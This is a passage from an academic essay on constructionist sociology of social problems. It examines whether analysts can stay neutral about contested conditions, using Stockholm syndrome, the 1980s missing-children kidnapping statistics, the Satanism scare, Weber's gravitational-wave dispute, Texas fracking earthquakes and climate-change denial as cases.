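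But the thesis may also be about why people use the term. Puddephatt paraphrases it this way, writing that if one can't fathom a woman's wanting to stay with an abusive husband, it is easier to cast her as irrational than to hear her side. On this version, people apply the label because they do not want to listen, which leaves out the possibility that some apply it because they have seen the signs. Graham and colleagues justified applying it to battered women by pointing to the similarity between their captivity and that of hostages. If the similarity is real, a reluctance to listen isn't needed to explain their use of the term. An analyst who attributes that reluctance to them has in effect judged their reason inadequate, which is a judgement about the condition itself.

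The same difficulty affects any explanation of the term's spread. An analyst who says that "Stockholm syndrome" spread because it was a handy way of dismissing people has to assume that it did not spread because therapists kept meeting patients whom it fitted. That is very close to the constancy assumption that Woolgar and Pawluch criticised in 1985. An analyst can avoid the assumption by reporting the spread without explaining it.

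### Whose theory is it?

The thesis is hard to reconcile with the strict programme in other ways too. Puddephatt notes that Adorjan and his colleagues attribute to the term a function that the people using it may not be fully aware of. Merton called such effects latent functions, and Spector and Kitsuse had objected to his readiness to correct laypeople. Their objection concerned moral judgements, so a strict analyst could answer that describing the effect of a phrase corrects nobody's morals. But a worried relative who was told that his concern for a woman in a cult works to silence her would probably take this as a moral correction.

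The thesis also resembles what some parties to the dispute already say. Ridley held that critics used the label because they feared what they could not understand. *The Myth of "Stockholm Syndrome" and other labels* draws on a presentation by Allan Wade, who listed the syndrome among many concepts that people can use to silence victims of violence who speak publicly about how institutions have treated them. The blog adds that the syndrome is a myth, which no strict analyst may say, but Wade's point about silencing is otherwise nearly the same as the sociologists' finding.

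Schneider insists on keeping the resources of claims-makers separate from those of the sociologists who study them. By that rule, Ridley's theory about her critics is data, as is their theory about her. An analyst who adopts Ridley's theory as a conclusion has taken her side, though on a question about arguments rather than psychiatry. The analyst may well be right to do so if many cases support the theory, since people involved in a dispute sometimes describe it accurately. But the analyst can no longer call the work neutral between Ridley and the critics.

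Stockholm syndrome is also awkward for the strict method because the same words can be both a symptom and a claim. A psychiatrist who believes in the syndrome recognises it partly by what people say, such as a hostage's public defence of her captor, which a constructionist classes as a claim. A careful analyst will record the words without implying that they aren't a symptom. But it is hard to stay neutral while relying on a supposed sufferer to explain what the label is for, because a psychiatrist who accepted the diagnosis would discount that explanation too.

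### The reply, and where the line went

According to Puddephatt, Pawluch concedes in a 2019 essay that nobody can practise an entirely strict constructionism, and she defends one that is merely "stricter". Her reasons are largely practical. Analysts who stay out of the dispute over whether a condition exists are less likely to get caught up in the political agendas they study or to draw conclusions their evidence cannot support. Pawluch also thinks there is plenty left to learn about what people claim and how they claim it, and she asks analysts to be aware of their choices and the consequences.

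Adorjan has also argued that the public benefits when an analyst takes no side, because the analyst can then set out the logic of every position in a dispute and readers can begin to see the matter from the other side. By this standard, work on his own subject, Stockholm syndrome, would have to present therapists' reasons for using the term as fully as Ridley's objections to it.

The main reply to Puddephatt's list is that facts about what people say are not facts about the condition they are discussing. A town clerk's count of letters about drinking in the square would be just as accurate if every letter were a hoax. Similarly, Adorjan and his colleagues can count newspaper articles on Stockholm syndrome without taking any view of the syndrome. Woolgar and Pawluch objected to unacknowledged judgements about the condition itself, so their objection does not apply to these counts, which rely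 on judgements about newspapers.

Puddephatt is right that the counts are factual claims, but that alone does not show any inconsistency. He also argues that the content of a claim is no easier to know than a condition, which bears on whether strict analysts have good reason to trust their own judgment about claims but not about conditions.

Schneider defends the boundary as a choice of data, as he does agnosticism in general. He has since called the stance "selective agnosticism", explaining that sociologists may not use their own morality or ideology to identify conditions as problems. By calling it selective, he admits that the analyst doubts some things and accepts others. He also asks whether the stance amounts to a "selective realism", the same error in the opposite direction, and answers that a theory gives the analyst a reason for the selection.

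An electoral boundary that follows a river may favour one party, but nobody calls it a gerrymander if officials fixed it in advance and applied the same rule everywhere. Strict constructionists likewise announce their line beforehand and draw it in the same place in every study, between what people say and what they say it about. Pfohl drew his through the middle of his subject, where his explanation needed it. The strict reply therefore answers the charge of gerrymandering as it applies to descriptions of claims, which covers a large part of the Stockholm syndrome study.

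Schneider's defence gives the analyst a reason to choose claims as her data, but it doesn't justify conclusions that go beyond those data. It therefore doesn't answer the charge of ontological gerrymandering once she starts to explain the claims. If she says that people use the term "Stockholm syndrome" because they are unwilling to listen, she is making a claim about their minds. If she says that the term spread because it was useful in arguments, she has ruled out other causes, including the possibility that it was accurate. In both cases she still draws a line between what she questions and what she takes as fact. She has only moved it from the condition to the motives of the people who speak about it, and she needs evidence to defend it there.

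Pollner, a sociologist who replied to Ibarra and Kitsuse in 1993, reached a similar verdict about the revised theory as a whole. He thought they had completely purged objectivism from the topic of constructionist research but kept it at the level of analysis. The strict analyst studies only definitions, but she reports on them as real things that are there to be found. Pollner still recommended the "ethnography of argument" as a productive response to the charge. He expected that people who tried to escape the conventions of ordinary explanation would keep failing, and he valued the failures because they reveal how strong those conventions are. This advice is more useful for studying sociologists than for learning about Stockholm syndrome.

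### What a strict analyst may write

The table compares sentences that follow the rule with sentences that break it. Those in the middle column would still need evidence, such as a search of newspapers, but that evidence would concern what people said.

| Subject | She may write | She may not write |
|---|---|---|
| The syndrome | Some writers on policing question how common it is. | It is rare, or it is a myth. |
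| Yvonne Ridley | Ridley rejected the label. | Ridley did not have the syndrome. |
| Battered women | Graham and colleagues compared them to hostages in 1988. | The comparison holds, or it is far-fetched. |
| The rise in mentions | A larger share of articles contained the phrase. | Mentions rose although cases did not. |
| People who use the term | Few articles that apply it to a convert report her reasons. | They use it because they are afraid of her reasons. |

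A single word can turn a description of a claim into a judgement of it. An analyst who writes that people "stretched" the term to cover pets, rather than "applied" it to them, implies that it did not really fit. Even "domain expansion" is neutral only if it refers to the range of cases people apply the term to. Someone who thinks that Graham and colleagues were right would say that they had recognised another instance of the same thing.

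The siege is a borderline case. An analyst who took the strict rule literally would write that Strentz describes a bank robbery in August 1973, without herself saying that one took place. Hardly anybody would write a whole article this way, and a "stricter" constructionist need not try, because the argument over the syndrome does not depend on doubting the robbery. She does have to be careful with the next claim in the story, that the hostages bonded with their captors, because the diagnosis starts from it.

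A strict analyst needs to take the most care with claims about causes. She can trace how a term spread. If she can show that Ochberg gave the FBI a definition and that police instructors then taught it, she can say that the instructors got the term from him. She can also say that battered women's advocates cited work on hostages, if their footnotes show it. But she can't say that the term would not have spread without these people, or that it spread so far because it was convenient, since both claims depend on how well it fitted the cases people met.

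A strict constructionist who studies only the claims made about Stockholm syndrome cannot tell a police negotiator whether hostages are likely to side with their captors, though she may be able to tell him how the idea got into his training manual. Joel Best thought this approach gave up too much, and most constructionists have agreed with him.

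## Missing children: why most constructionists kept the facts in

Best agrees with strict analysts that claims-making creates social problems, but he disagrees with them about what the analyst may know. He has long defended contextual constructionism, in which the analyst studies claims but may use evidence about conditions to explain or assess them. "Calling a statement a claim does not discredit it," Best wrote in 1989. Hier quotes this line in *Social Problems and the Contextual Compromise* (2019) to show why contextual analysts feel free to judge some claims better supported than others. Sociologists can sometimes find out whether a claim is true, and Best tried to do this for the American campaign over missing children.

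### Fifty thousand kidnappings

Americans apparently began to use the phrase "missing children" in 1981, according to *"Smart" Policy Decisions to Combat a Social Problem* (Muschert, Young-Spillers and Carr, 2006). Six-year-old Etan Patz had disappeared in 1979, and in 1981 a kidnapper took Adam Walsh from a department store and murdered him. Parents of victims went to Congress and the press. By the mid-1980s, Americans saw photographs of missing children on milk cartons, grocery bags and billboards, and toy shops and fast-food restaurants handed out advice on preventing abduction (Best, *Rhetoric in Claims-Making*, reprinted 1994).

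In *Rhetoric in Claims-Making*, Best (1987) sorted the campaigners' arguments into grounds, warrants and conclusions, using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme. Their grounds, the information they offered, were a broad definition of the problem, horrifying examples and large estimates. Their warrants, the principles that led from this information to the conclusion, were that children are priceless and blameless and that evil people threaten them. They concluded that the country needed more awareness, prevention and social control. A strict analyst could have written all of this, since it concerns only how people argued.

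Two years later, in *Dark Figures and Child Victims*, Best (1989) checked the campaigners' statistics. The campaigners had spoken of 50,000 abductions by strangers a year, 40,000 permanently missing victims, 500 homicides connected with abduction and 5,000 unidentified bodies of children. Best compared these figures with data from the FBI, the National Crime Information Center, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and the National Child Safety Council, and with records of homicides and unidentified remains. He found no evidence for any of the four figures. The most serious cases, in which the child died or stayed missing for a long time, numbered possibly 200 to 600 a year.

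Best's two papers help to explain how campaigners attached a very large number to a very rare crime. The campaigners defined the problem broadly, which raised the count, and used murdered children as frightening examples. Muschert and colleagues, citing the 1987 article, report estimates of two million missing children a year, of whom parents without custody had taken 100,000 and strangers between 4,000 and 50,000. They also report that most people told pollsters that strangers took the majority of missing children. But even on the campaigners' own highest estimate, strangers took only one missing child in forty. An analyst could have noticed this mismatch without consulting official records.

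Official records also show that the 50,000 figure was wrong, so the actual number of kidnappings cannot have caused the alarm. An analyst who knows this has a reason to ask where the number came from. Muschert and colleagues explain that there was almost no research at the time, and that people treated activists as experts and accepted figures that reflected the activists' definitions and limited knowledge.

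However, the comparison can't explain why the public believed the figure. Someone reading a leaflet cannot tell a wrong number from a right one, and an accurate 50,000 would have been just as persuasive. Nor does it explain why the campaign began around 1981, because Best estimates only how many cases there were (200 to 600), not whether they were increasing. If stranger kidnappings had doubled from 200 to 400 in the late 1970s, the campaigners would still have been exaggerating greatly, but the increase might have helped to prompt the campaign. Best can say that the campaigners' figures were too high without making the constancy assumption, but he would need it, or some evidence in its place, to say that nothing about kidnapping itself had prompted the campaign.

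### What entitles Best to his count

Best treats campaigners' statistics as claims and agencies' records as facts. One chapter of his *Threatened Children* is called "The Numbers Game: Statistics as Claims". Woolgar and Pawluch objected to this kind of distinction, because the FBI has definitions and interests too. Best acknowledges that the data from each source reflect the practices and definitions of the agency that compiled them, and that the scope of the problem depends on how broadly one defines stranger abduction.

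The number of abducted children depends heavily on how abduction is defined. When the US Department of Justice introduced its second national study of missing children, it explained that in law an abduction can consist of holding people against their will for a modest amount of time or moving them a short distance, which often happens during other crimes. Its researchers therefore used two definitions. The broad one included cases in which someone outside the family held a child by force or threat for at least an hour. The narrow one, "stereotypical kidnapping", required a stranger or slight acquaintance who kept the child overnight, took the child at least fifty miles, demanded a ransom, or intended to kill or keep the child. For the late 1990s, Muschert and colleagues give figures of 33,000 under the broad definition and 115 under the narrow one.

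On the broad definition, the campaigners' figure of 50,000 does not look absurd, even though the 33,000 includes abductions by people the child knew. Best can call the figure a gross exaggeration only if it referred to the narrow kind of case. He has good reason to read it that way, because the campaigners illustrated their numbers with children like Adam Walsh, and their audience took them to mean such children. He therefore had to study the campaigners' claims, including their leaflets, to know which official count to compare with their figure.

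Best's other reason for trusting the records is that they reinforce one another, but they do so only roughly. The FBI had 67 cases of children kidnapped by strangers in 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985), and in January 1989 the Department of Justice estimated that strangers kidnapped and murdered between 52 and 158 children a year. Agreement between the sources also counts for less because several of them depend on what people report to the police. The homicide files are more independent, since the police may find a body even if nobody has reported a kidnapping.

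But Best doesn't need an accurate count. To defend the figure of 50,000, a campaigner would have to argue that the authorities had missed about 99 of every 100 serious cases, and few parents would fail to report that a stranger had taken their child. (The Department of Justice, which later used police reports to count stereotypical kidnappings, presumed that unreported ones were extremely rare but did not measure them.) The same records are much weaker evidence against the campaigners' lowest estimate of 4,000, because a moderately broader definition could account for the whole difference. An analyst therefore has to defend the official figure more carefully when a claim is closer to it.

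Claims can also prompt the official count that is later used to judge them. Education Week (1990) reported that Congress had ordered the first national study because of fears that strangers were abducting more and more children. The researchers telephoned 10,544 caregivers, and their most prominent figure was about 350,000 abductions by family members, several times the campaigners' 100,000. Best joined the critics of this figure. The researchers had defined family abduction broadly, and projections from the records of eight state clearinghouses were much lower, though probably in part because the police did not report every case to them. If official counts always outranked campaigners' estimates, Best would have had to conclude instead that the campaigners had greatly underestimated family abductions. He was right to examine the government's method as he had examined the campaigners', but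 he could not then defend his earlier figures merely by pointing out that they were official.

The last audit question is whether the conclusion depends on which claims the analyst questions and which he accepts as fact. Best's analysis of the campaigners' rhetoric would stand even if all their figures had been correct, so it doesn't depend on that choice. His finding that they exaggerated does depend on it, but he names the records he relied on, so a critic can check them.

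### Satanists and the case against strictness

Best made his general case in "But Seriously Folks", his 1993 chapter replying to Ibarra and Kitsuse. His example was the American scare over Satanism. By the late 1980s, television programmes and professional seminars were warning of a secret blood cult that practised sexual abuse and human sacrifice. As Hier summarises the chapter, a strict analyst would study what police officers, social workers, journalists and specialists in ritual crime said about the cult. She would not ask whether anyone belonged to it, or why the warnings came in the 1980s instead of the 1960s or 1970s. Best thought these were among the most useful questions a sociologist could answer.

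Best also argued that nobody can carry out a strict analysis consistently. A sociologist who writes that American police officers attended seminars on ritual crime in the 1980s has already assumed a country, a decade, a profession and a set of events. Pawluch has conceded this, as her "stricter" constructionism shows. Best thinks that since analysts have to use facts, they should use them openly, while Pawluch thinks they should still avoid facts about the disputed condition as far as they can. The impossibility of perfect strictness does not settle their disagreement, because a standard that nobody can fully meet may still be worth approaching.

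The argument about explanation is stronger, though it combines two kinds of fact. Best placed the Satanism scare in a decade when Americans were also worried about serial murder, missing children, heavy-metal music and child sexual abuse. These are facts about the setting, and an analyst can report them without deciding whether Satanists were sacrificing anyone. If she says that the setting explains the warnings, she also needs facts about the condition. If blood cults really had begun to spread in the 1980s, the warnings might have had little to do with the other worries. Hacking could dismiss the British version of the scare because investigators had looked for the cults and found no evidence of them.

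Kitsuse and Spector had allowed for such research. In a 1973 passage that Hier quotes, they wrote that it is "an empirical question" whether certain types of conditions go with certain types of claims. Answering that question requires measuring the conditions.

Looking back after forty years, Spector admired Woolgar and Pawluch's paper but said that its point was essentially philosophical and that sociologists are not philosophers. He did not much mind whether young sociologists were strict or contextual as long as they did not centre their studies on the causes of the condition. This is a fair reply to someone who demands that sociologists explain how knowledge is possible before they write about a topic such as Satanism. It does not help a sociologist who has assumed that marijuana stayed the same or that kidnappings did not increase, because those are factual claims that may be false.

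### Who decides what the context is?

Contextual analysts tend to describe the context of a claim as plain fact. Nichols (2015), in *Contextual Understanding in Constructionism*, finds this strange, since the same analysts are so careful about how others define problems. Claimants define their contexts too, and they may disagree about them. During the 1993 siege of the Branch Davidians, a religious group in Waco, Texas, law enforcement officers seem to have thought they were dealing with a national rise in paramilitary groups, while the people inside thought they were living in the final days of the earth. Nichols believes this difference was probably an important factor in the deaths of more than seventy people. An analyst who described the context only as "rising anti-government activity" would have adopted law enforcement's view of it.

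Claimants may also choose a context because it helps them, which Nichols calls context gaming. For example, Best says that Child Find, an organisation that searched for missing children, found it advantageous to link its cause to public sympathy for parents whose children had been abducted by strangers. Nichols thinks analysts do the same, since they are more likely to get jobs and be published if they explain a problem by forces their colleagues already blame, such as neoliberalism or corporate lobbying. He therefore advises analysts to identify the claimants' view of the context first and then examine their own view just as closely.

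However, Nichols also tells analysts to look for influences that nobody has noticed, such as differences in birth rates between Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland. Contexts like these are not anyone's construction. A difference that nobody has noticed cannot be part of how claimants define their situation, so the analyst has to establish it from population records, as Best established his number of kidnappings.

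Naming a context is also much easier than showing that it had an effect. Nichols observes that sociologists have no agreed procedure for deciding which contexts matter, and that most studies use between none and three. In one of his own examples, he says that claims about gun control were better received after the shooting of President Reagan in 1981, and that Congress passed the Brady Bill, which required background checks on gun buyers. Congress did not pass that bill until 1993, so although the shooting may well have helped, an analyst would still have to explain the twelve years in between.

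Hier objects more generally that if analysts explain claims as products of their historical circumstances, it becomes unclear what the claimants contribute. This is a danger for studies that do little more than attribute an anxious campaign to an anxious decade. It is less of a danger for Best's study, because he shows what campaigners did with the materials they had, including which cases they chose and how they defined the problem. Best (2015), in *Beyond Case Studies*, also describes claimants who reuse the frames, skills and allies of earlier campaigns. Analysts can trace these connections through documents, and the connections explain more than the mood of a decade does.

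### When explaining becomes debunking

Debunking constructionism, which tries to show that the claims about a problem are false or exaggerated, uses much the same evidence as contextual work, so the two are easy to confuse. Hier thinks that the usefulness of the contextual approach for discrediting fanciful claims has blurred the line between it and the study of moral panics. One way to tell debunking from contextual work is to imagine that the claims had been true. If the agencies had confirmed 50,000 kidnappings a year, Best could still have published his analysis of how the campaigners argued, but a sociologist who only wanted to debunk the campaign would have had nothing to write about.

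Best also does some debunking. He concludes in *Dark Figures and Child Victims* that nobody should use exaggerated statistics to increase parents' and children's unreasonable fears or to expand forms of social control that erode civil liberties. Many readers will agree, but this conclusion depends on both the number of kidnappings and how much one values civil liberties.

Muschert and colleagues went further. They studied 98 *New York Times* articles on child kidnapping from the year after a man abducted Elizabeth Smart from her Utah bedroom in June 2002. Of the articles about particular abductions, more than four in five concerned stereotypical kidnappings and only 3 percent concerned abductions by family members, although family abductions made up about four in five of the cases in the federal study. Muschert and colleagues concluded that AMBER plans, under which states broadcast alerts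 about abducted children, were misguided because they did not address the larger problem.

Muschert and colleagues introduce the newspaper articles and the federal study as two varieties of claims, but then use the federal study to correct the articles. They justify this by saying that the federal studies are the most rigorous source available. Even with good figures, their conclusion about AMBER plans depends on assuming that the most common kind of abduction deserves the most attention. A parent might reasonably answer that a rarer crime deserves more if it is more likely to end in a child's death.

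### Do all three versions depend on conditions?

Thibodeaux (2014), in *Three Versions of Constructionism and their Reliance on Social Conditions*, argues that strict, contextual and debunking constructionists have all failed to eliminate social conditions as causes. In his view, strict analysts cannot ground their studies in evidence without referring to conditions. Contextual analysts gerrymander conditions out of their list of causes. Debunkers assume objectivism is true and then present their negative findings as constructionism.

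Thibodeaux is right that strict analysts need facts about the setting in which people make claims, but this makes them inconsistent only if "conditions" is defined broadly enough to include that setting. The study of the term "Stockholm syndrome" relied on facts about newspapers and databases, which strictness allows because it forbids only statements about the condition that the claims describe.

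His charge against contextual analysts is partly fair to Best. Best gives a reason for rejecting one condition as a cause, since 50,000 kidnappings that did not happen cannot have alarmed anyone. But real kidnappings helped start the campaign. The disappearance of Etan Patz and the murder of Adam Walsh were two of the cases that first drew national attention. An analyst who moves from "the figures were exaggerated" to "the rhetoric explains the alarm" leaves these events out. She can correct this by asking why the two cases set off a national campaign when earlier ones, if there were any like them, did not.

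Thibodeaux overstates the case against debunkers. Someone who denies that strangers kidnapped 50,000 children assumes there is a fact about how many they kidnapped. But objectivism is also a view about what makes something a social problem, and a debunker need not share that view. Muschert and colleagues come close to it when they treat family abduction as the larger problem that policymakers have neglected.

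Thibodeaux proposes studying how social, political and economic opportunities affect when a problem becomes prominent and what form it takes. On Hier's reading, this does not mean returning to the study of harmful conditions. For the missing children campaign, it would mean asking what made Congress and the television networks ready to listen in the early 1980s. This is a good question, but an analyst who attributes the campaign's success to such opportunities still has to rule out a rise in kidnapping, so she can't ignore the harmful condition altogether.

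### How the contextual view became the usual one

Nichols writes that the strict approach became a minority position and the contextual one the most common. Hier agrees, and says that a "contextual compromise" has sustained the field for at least two decades. Both know this literature well, but neither reports a count of studies, and the label covers a wide range of work. Nichols suggests that even Spector and Kitsuse were arguably contextual constructionists, because they wrote in 1977 with a clear sense of their own professional setting, but a definition that loose would include almost everyone. The contextual approach is probably also common because it is convenient. A contextual analyst can describe how people argue, use official statistics when they help, and say something useful to policymakers without solving the problem that Woolgar and Pawluch raised.

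Analysts who allow themselves to use facts must also support them. The table lists sentences that an analyst of the missing children campaign could write and the evidence she would need for each.

| She may write | She then owes |
|---|---|
| Campaigners spoke of 50,000 stranger abductions a year. | The leaflets, testimony or articles in which they did so. |
| That figure was far too high. | A count that uses the definition their audience had in mind, and a reason to think it did not miss most cases. |
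| Concern grew although kidnappings did not. | Counts from several years by the same method, precise enough to reveal an increase. |
| The campaign succeeded because people were already worried about child abuse. | Evidence that the worry came first and that campaigners drew on it, and ideally a similar campaign that failed without it. |
| Campaigners exaggerated in order to win support. | Letters, minutes or interviews that reveal what they believed at the time. |
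| Congress overreacted. | Evidence about the danger, and a defended standard for how much response it deserved. |

The third sentence in the table is harder to support than it looks. The American magazine Reason compared federal estimates of 115 stereotypical kidnappings in the 1990s and 105 in 2010–11, which the Department of Justice considered statistically equivalent. This is much better evidence of constancy than anyone offered for marijuana. But the Department had warned that its earlier estimate was quite imprecise because it rested on very few cases, and a survey that imprecise could miss a substantial change. The last sentence is a judgement of disproportion, which studies of moral panic require.

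An analyst's task is easier when the claimants themselves come to accept the evidence. Child Find had strongly supported the estimate of 50,000, but by September 1985 it was estimating that strangers abducted fewer than 600 children a year, and its director told the Los Angeles Times that there was "a tremendous scare on". When Best published his own estimate of 200 to 600 in 1989, he was no longer contradicting the best-known organisation in the campaign.

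## Gravitational waves, fracking and climate change: suspending judgement only where experts disagree

After Child Find lowered its estimate, an analyst who still called 50,000 kidnappings a year "putative" would have been suspending judgement on a question that the figure's chief supporter had settled. Puddephatt thinks analysts should accept points that nobody is working to question, as in this case, and suspend judgement on points that people actively dispute, whether they concern conditions or claims. He offers this controversy rule as a way to resolve the dispute between strict and contextual constructionists.

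### Interview transcripts and crime rates

Puddephatt starts from the American pragmatist philosopher George Herbert Mead, a teacher of Herbert Blumer, whose work influenced the early constructionists. Mead distinguished the "I", the self as it acts, from the "Me", the self as one looks back on it. Nobody can observe the "I" directly, because by the time one reflects on it, it has become a "Me". Even to know my own mind, I have to examine it as an object. Other people's minds are harder still to know, since I have only their words and behaviour to go on.

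Suppose a sociologist interviews the shopkeeper who complained about the drunks. He records her, types up the recording and infers from the transcript what she is claiming. A criminologist who estimates the town's youth crime rate from police statistics is also inferring something she has not observed. Puddephatt asks why the transcript should be better evidence of the claim than the statistics are of the crime rate. The shopkeeper may misspeak, just as the police may fail to record an offence. Yet strict constructionists call the crime rate putative and never the claim, and he finds no reason for this difference in how we know about either.

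He is right that claims are not transparent, but in a given study they can still be easier to know than conditions. Anyone can check the wording of a newspaper article, whereas parents who beat their children usually hide it. The strict analyst therefore has an advantage when she reports what people wrote, though a smaller one when she says what they meant.

The parity argument also gives an analyst no basis for deciding what to accept. If claims and conditions are equally uncertain, she could as easily doubt both as trust both. Puddephatt therefore needs another premise, and he takes it from the sociologists of science Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch, who deliberately studied cases in which scientists had split into rival camps. Collins and Pinch stayed agnostic because they lacked the expertise to judge which camp was right, and that reason no longer applies once the scientists agree. From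 Latour he takes the idea that a fact can be more or less stable at different times, and that people can reopen one that had seemed settled. He thinks the study of Stockholm syndrome worked so well because the researchers were already, perhaps without realising it, suspending judgement only where experts disagreed.

### Joseph Weber's aluminium bars

Collins spent much of his career studying one such dispute. Gravitational waves are ripples in space and time that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them as tiny vibrations in large aluminium bars. Other groups built bars of their own, found nothing, and concluded that he had recorded noise.

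Experiments alone could not easily settle the argument, because of what Collins called the experimenters' regress. To know whether a detector worked, physicists had to know whether it should be registering waves, and to know that, they needed a working detector. According to Puddephatt, Collins held that the critics won by destroying Weber's credibility, not necessarily through the weight of evidence, and that Weber's funding then stopped.

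In February 2016 the physicists who run LIGO, a pair of detectors that send laser beams along arms four kilometres long, announced that they had detected a gravitational wave. Three physicists won the Nobel Prize for this work the next year. Puddephatt tells this as a surprise ending, with the phrase "lo and behold", to show that nobody can foresee how a controversy will turn out. A reader could easily conclude from this account that Weber had been right.

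Weber was right that gravitational waves exist and that instruments on earth can detect them. Most of his critics also believed in the waves, since they accepted Einstein's theory, but they denied that the waves had caused the vibrations in his bars. LIGO's result doesn't support Weber on that point. Its first signal, detected in 2015, came from two black holes that had merged more than a billion light years away, and it changed the length of each of LIGO's arms by far less than the width of a proton. Weber's bars were thousands of times too insensitive to detect such a wave. Waves that shook the bars as often as he reported would have had to be vastly stronger, and critics had calculated that our galaxy would need to be losing mass at an implausible rate to produce them. LIGO's detection cannot prove what shook Weber's bars in 1969, but it has made his reading of his data look less likely.

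An analyst who applies the controversy rule therefore has to say exactly what people are disputing. If she writes that the existence of gravitational waves was in doubt in the 1970s, she suspends judgement on something few physicists contested, and she will then mistake LIGO's announcement for a verdict on Weber's claim to have detected the waves.

Collins's explanation of the outcome is also harder to keep neutral than his description of it. Weber once reported that his bar and another group's had registered the same events, but the two groups had labelled their tapes in different time zones, so the matching events were hours apart. A mistake like that damages a physicist's reputation because it is evidence about his work. Collins knew of it, and argued that physicists disagreed about which of Weber's mistakes mattered. Even so, an analyst who says that lost credibility, rather than the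 evidence, decided the dispute has formed a view of how good the evidence was.

### Earthquakes in Texas

In 2017 Jerry Williams published a study of the dispute over whether fracking, in which companies force fluid into rock to release oil and gas, was causing earthquakes in Texas. As Puddephatt summarises it, everyone agreed that fracking and earthquakes had both increased over the same period, but they disagreed about whether the fracking was causing the earthquakes. Williams accepted both increases and suspended judgement only on the causal link. He found that people's views on the link divided largely by worldview, with religious and economic outlooks on one side and scientific and environmental ones on the other.

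Williams does better than Pfohl on the audit questions. He treats the causal link as a claim and the drilling and the earthquakes as fact, and he can defend that division because both sides accept it. But his conclusion depends on scientists not knowing whether fracking causes earthquakes. If they do not know, it is reasonable to look to worldviews to explain why ordinary people feel so sure. If they do know, some people may believe in the link simply because scientists have told them about it, and the sociologist mainly has to explain why others do not.

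Puddephatt says that Williams had to stay agnostic because science had not had time to rule out coincidence. By 2017 that was only partly true. Seismologists distinguish fracking itself from disposing of the waste water from oil and gas wells, which companies inject deep underground. In 2015 a team led from Southern Methodist University in Dallas concluded that injecting waste water and pumping out brine near a fault had most likely caused a series of earthquakes around the town of Azle. The evidence that waste water injection caused earthquakes was much stronger than the evidence that fracking itself did, but many residents probably used "fracking" to mean the whole operation. An analyst who suspends judgement on "the link" therefore has to say which link she means and who still doubts it.

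### Climate change and the charge of helping deniers

People in the climate dispute do not share a set of accepted facts, because some deny that human beings are warming the planet. Puddephatt accepts the consensus of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, that climate change exists and that people cause it. He would suspend judgement on what researchers still dispute, such as how large the human share is, which models are most accurate and how best to respond. He therefore relies here on what experts accept, whereas in the Texas case he relied on what everyone accepted. He does not comment on this change, but he needs it, because otherwise any determined minority could oblige sociologists to suspend judgement on anything.

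Environmental sociologists had been arguing about this since the 1990s. In *Science studies, climate change and the prospects for constructivist critique*, Demeritt (2006) counts Raymond Murphy among the critics who in the mid-1990s connected the sociology of science with climate sceptics' efforts to take apart the scientific case for cutting emissions. They feared that if nobody can judge between the scientist and the sceptic, the sceptic has won, because governments will do nothing. Riley Dunlap and William Catton argued in 1994 that if people see global change as primarily a social construction, "then it poses little threat to the future of our species".

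That inference takes "social construction" to mean that the warming is not real, which is only one of the phrase's meanings. Burningham and Cooper (1999), in *Being Constructive*, replied similarly that most constructionist studies of the environment take a mild form that looks nothing like what critics describe, and that critics misrepresent the more radical form too. Puddephatt reports that Burningham and Cooper also argued that agnosticism may be more ethical while a dispute is unsettled. For instance, a sociologist who had taken a firm stand on genetically modified food could have turned out to be wrong once the evidence was in.

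But the critics had a real target. In 1990 the American environmental sociologist Frederick Buttel and two colleagues wrote that the consensus on the greenhouse effect had outrun the scientific data, and they called the environmental movement's support for it a noble lie. The question was more open then, and the IPCC did not expect anyone to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect beyond doubt for another decade or more. Buttel and his colleagues could have cited that and suspended judgement. Instead they judged the evidence to be weak, which is a claim about climate science. The critics can fairly blame them for that claim, but it is no argument against agnosticism, because they abandoned agnosticism when they made it.

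The sceptics made little use of relativism. Demeritt points out that American conservatives attacked climate research in the name of "sound science". When the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, sued to block a federal climate assessment, it argued that hypotheses must be verified by observation before anyone treats them as facts. Sociologists like Collins had spent years showing that this picture of science is idealised. A constructionist could have replied that all research involves interpretation and that this does not make climate research unsound.

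### When someone manufactures the dispute

Puddephatt would have analysts look at how controversial an idea is and "whether there is energy being used to fuel the disagreement". In the climate dispute, money supplied much of that energy. Demeritt describes how companies with an interest in fossil fuels amplified the sceptics, while think tanks and industry-funded political groups spent millions on newspaper editorials and advertising that bypassed scientific journals. In a leaked paper, Republican strategists advised candidates to "challenge the science", because voters would change their views if they came to believe the science was settled. An analyst who went by how heated the dispute was would have suspended judgement, as the strategists hoped.

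Documents like this one show that some people wanted the question to look open. But people also have selfish reasons for promoting disputes that really are open, so to call a dispute "manufactured" an analyst also needs evidence that researchers had largely stopped disagreeing. The historian Naomi Oreskes, whom Demeritt cites, supplied some in 2004 when she examined 928 abstracts of scientific papers on climate change and found none that rejected the consensus view. A strict analyst could report her count, because it is a fact about claims. An analyst following the controversy rule would also accept that people are warming the planet, because the researchers agree.

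### Following the chain behind a claim

Two claims can be compared by how they were put together as well as by how many people agree with them. Jared Del Rosso, a sociologist who draws on Latour, asks whether constructionists really see no difference between claims about AIDS and claims about satanic cults in the 1980s. He proposes to follow the chain of people, instruments and records behind each claim. Del Rosso and Esala (2015), in *Constructionism and the Textuality of Social Problems*, had already argued that written texts make a version of reality durable and mobile, so that people far away in time or place can use it in their own claims.

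Puddephatt illustrates the method with American elections. An official's statement that a count was sound rests on proofs of citizenship and residence, ballots, scanners, volunteers, software and recount procedures in many districts. Someone who alleges fraud without evidence at any of these points has a much shorter chain, and Puddephatt thinks this makes the allegation less likely to be true. Latour tells a similar story about a climatologist who spoke to a group of French industrialists. The climatologist described the weather stations, buoys, satellites and computers behind his results, the number of researchers and how they checked one another's data, instead of appealing to the authority of science. The deniers had no comparable network of instruments and researchers.

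An analyst can make this comparison without being a climatologist, which is a considerable advantage over deferring to the experts. But she cannot judge a chain by its length alone. Weber's chain was also long, with suspended bars, electronic amplifiers, two sites hundreds of miles apart and a computer to look for matches, and it failed because of the clocks. The campaigners' figure of 50,000 kidnappings was widely repeated in print with no count behind it. Recounts and a second group's thermometers matter because they could have shown the original claim to be wrong. Del Rosso, who is more cautious than Puddephatt here, holds that the constructionist should not rule on which claim is correct, though describing the chains may help other people to do so.

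### Who decides that a matter is settled?

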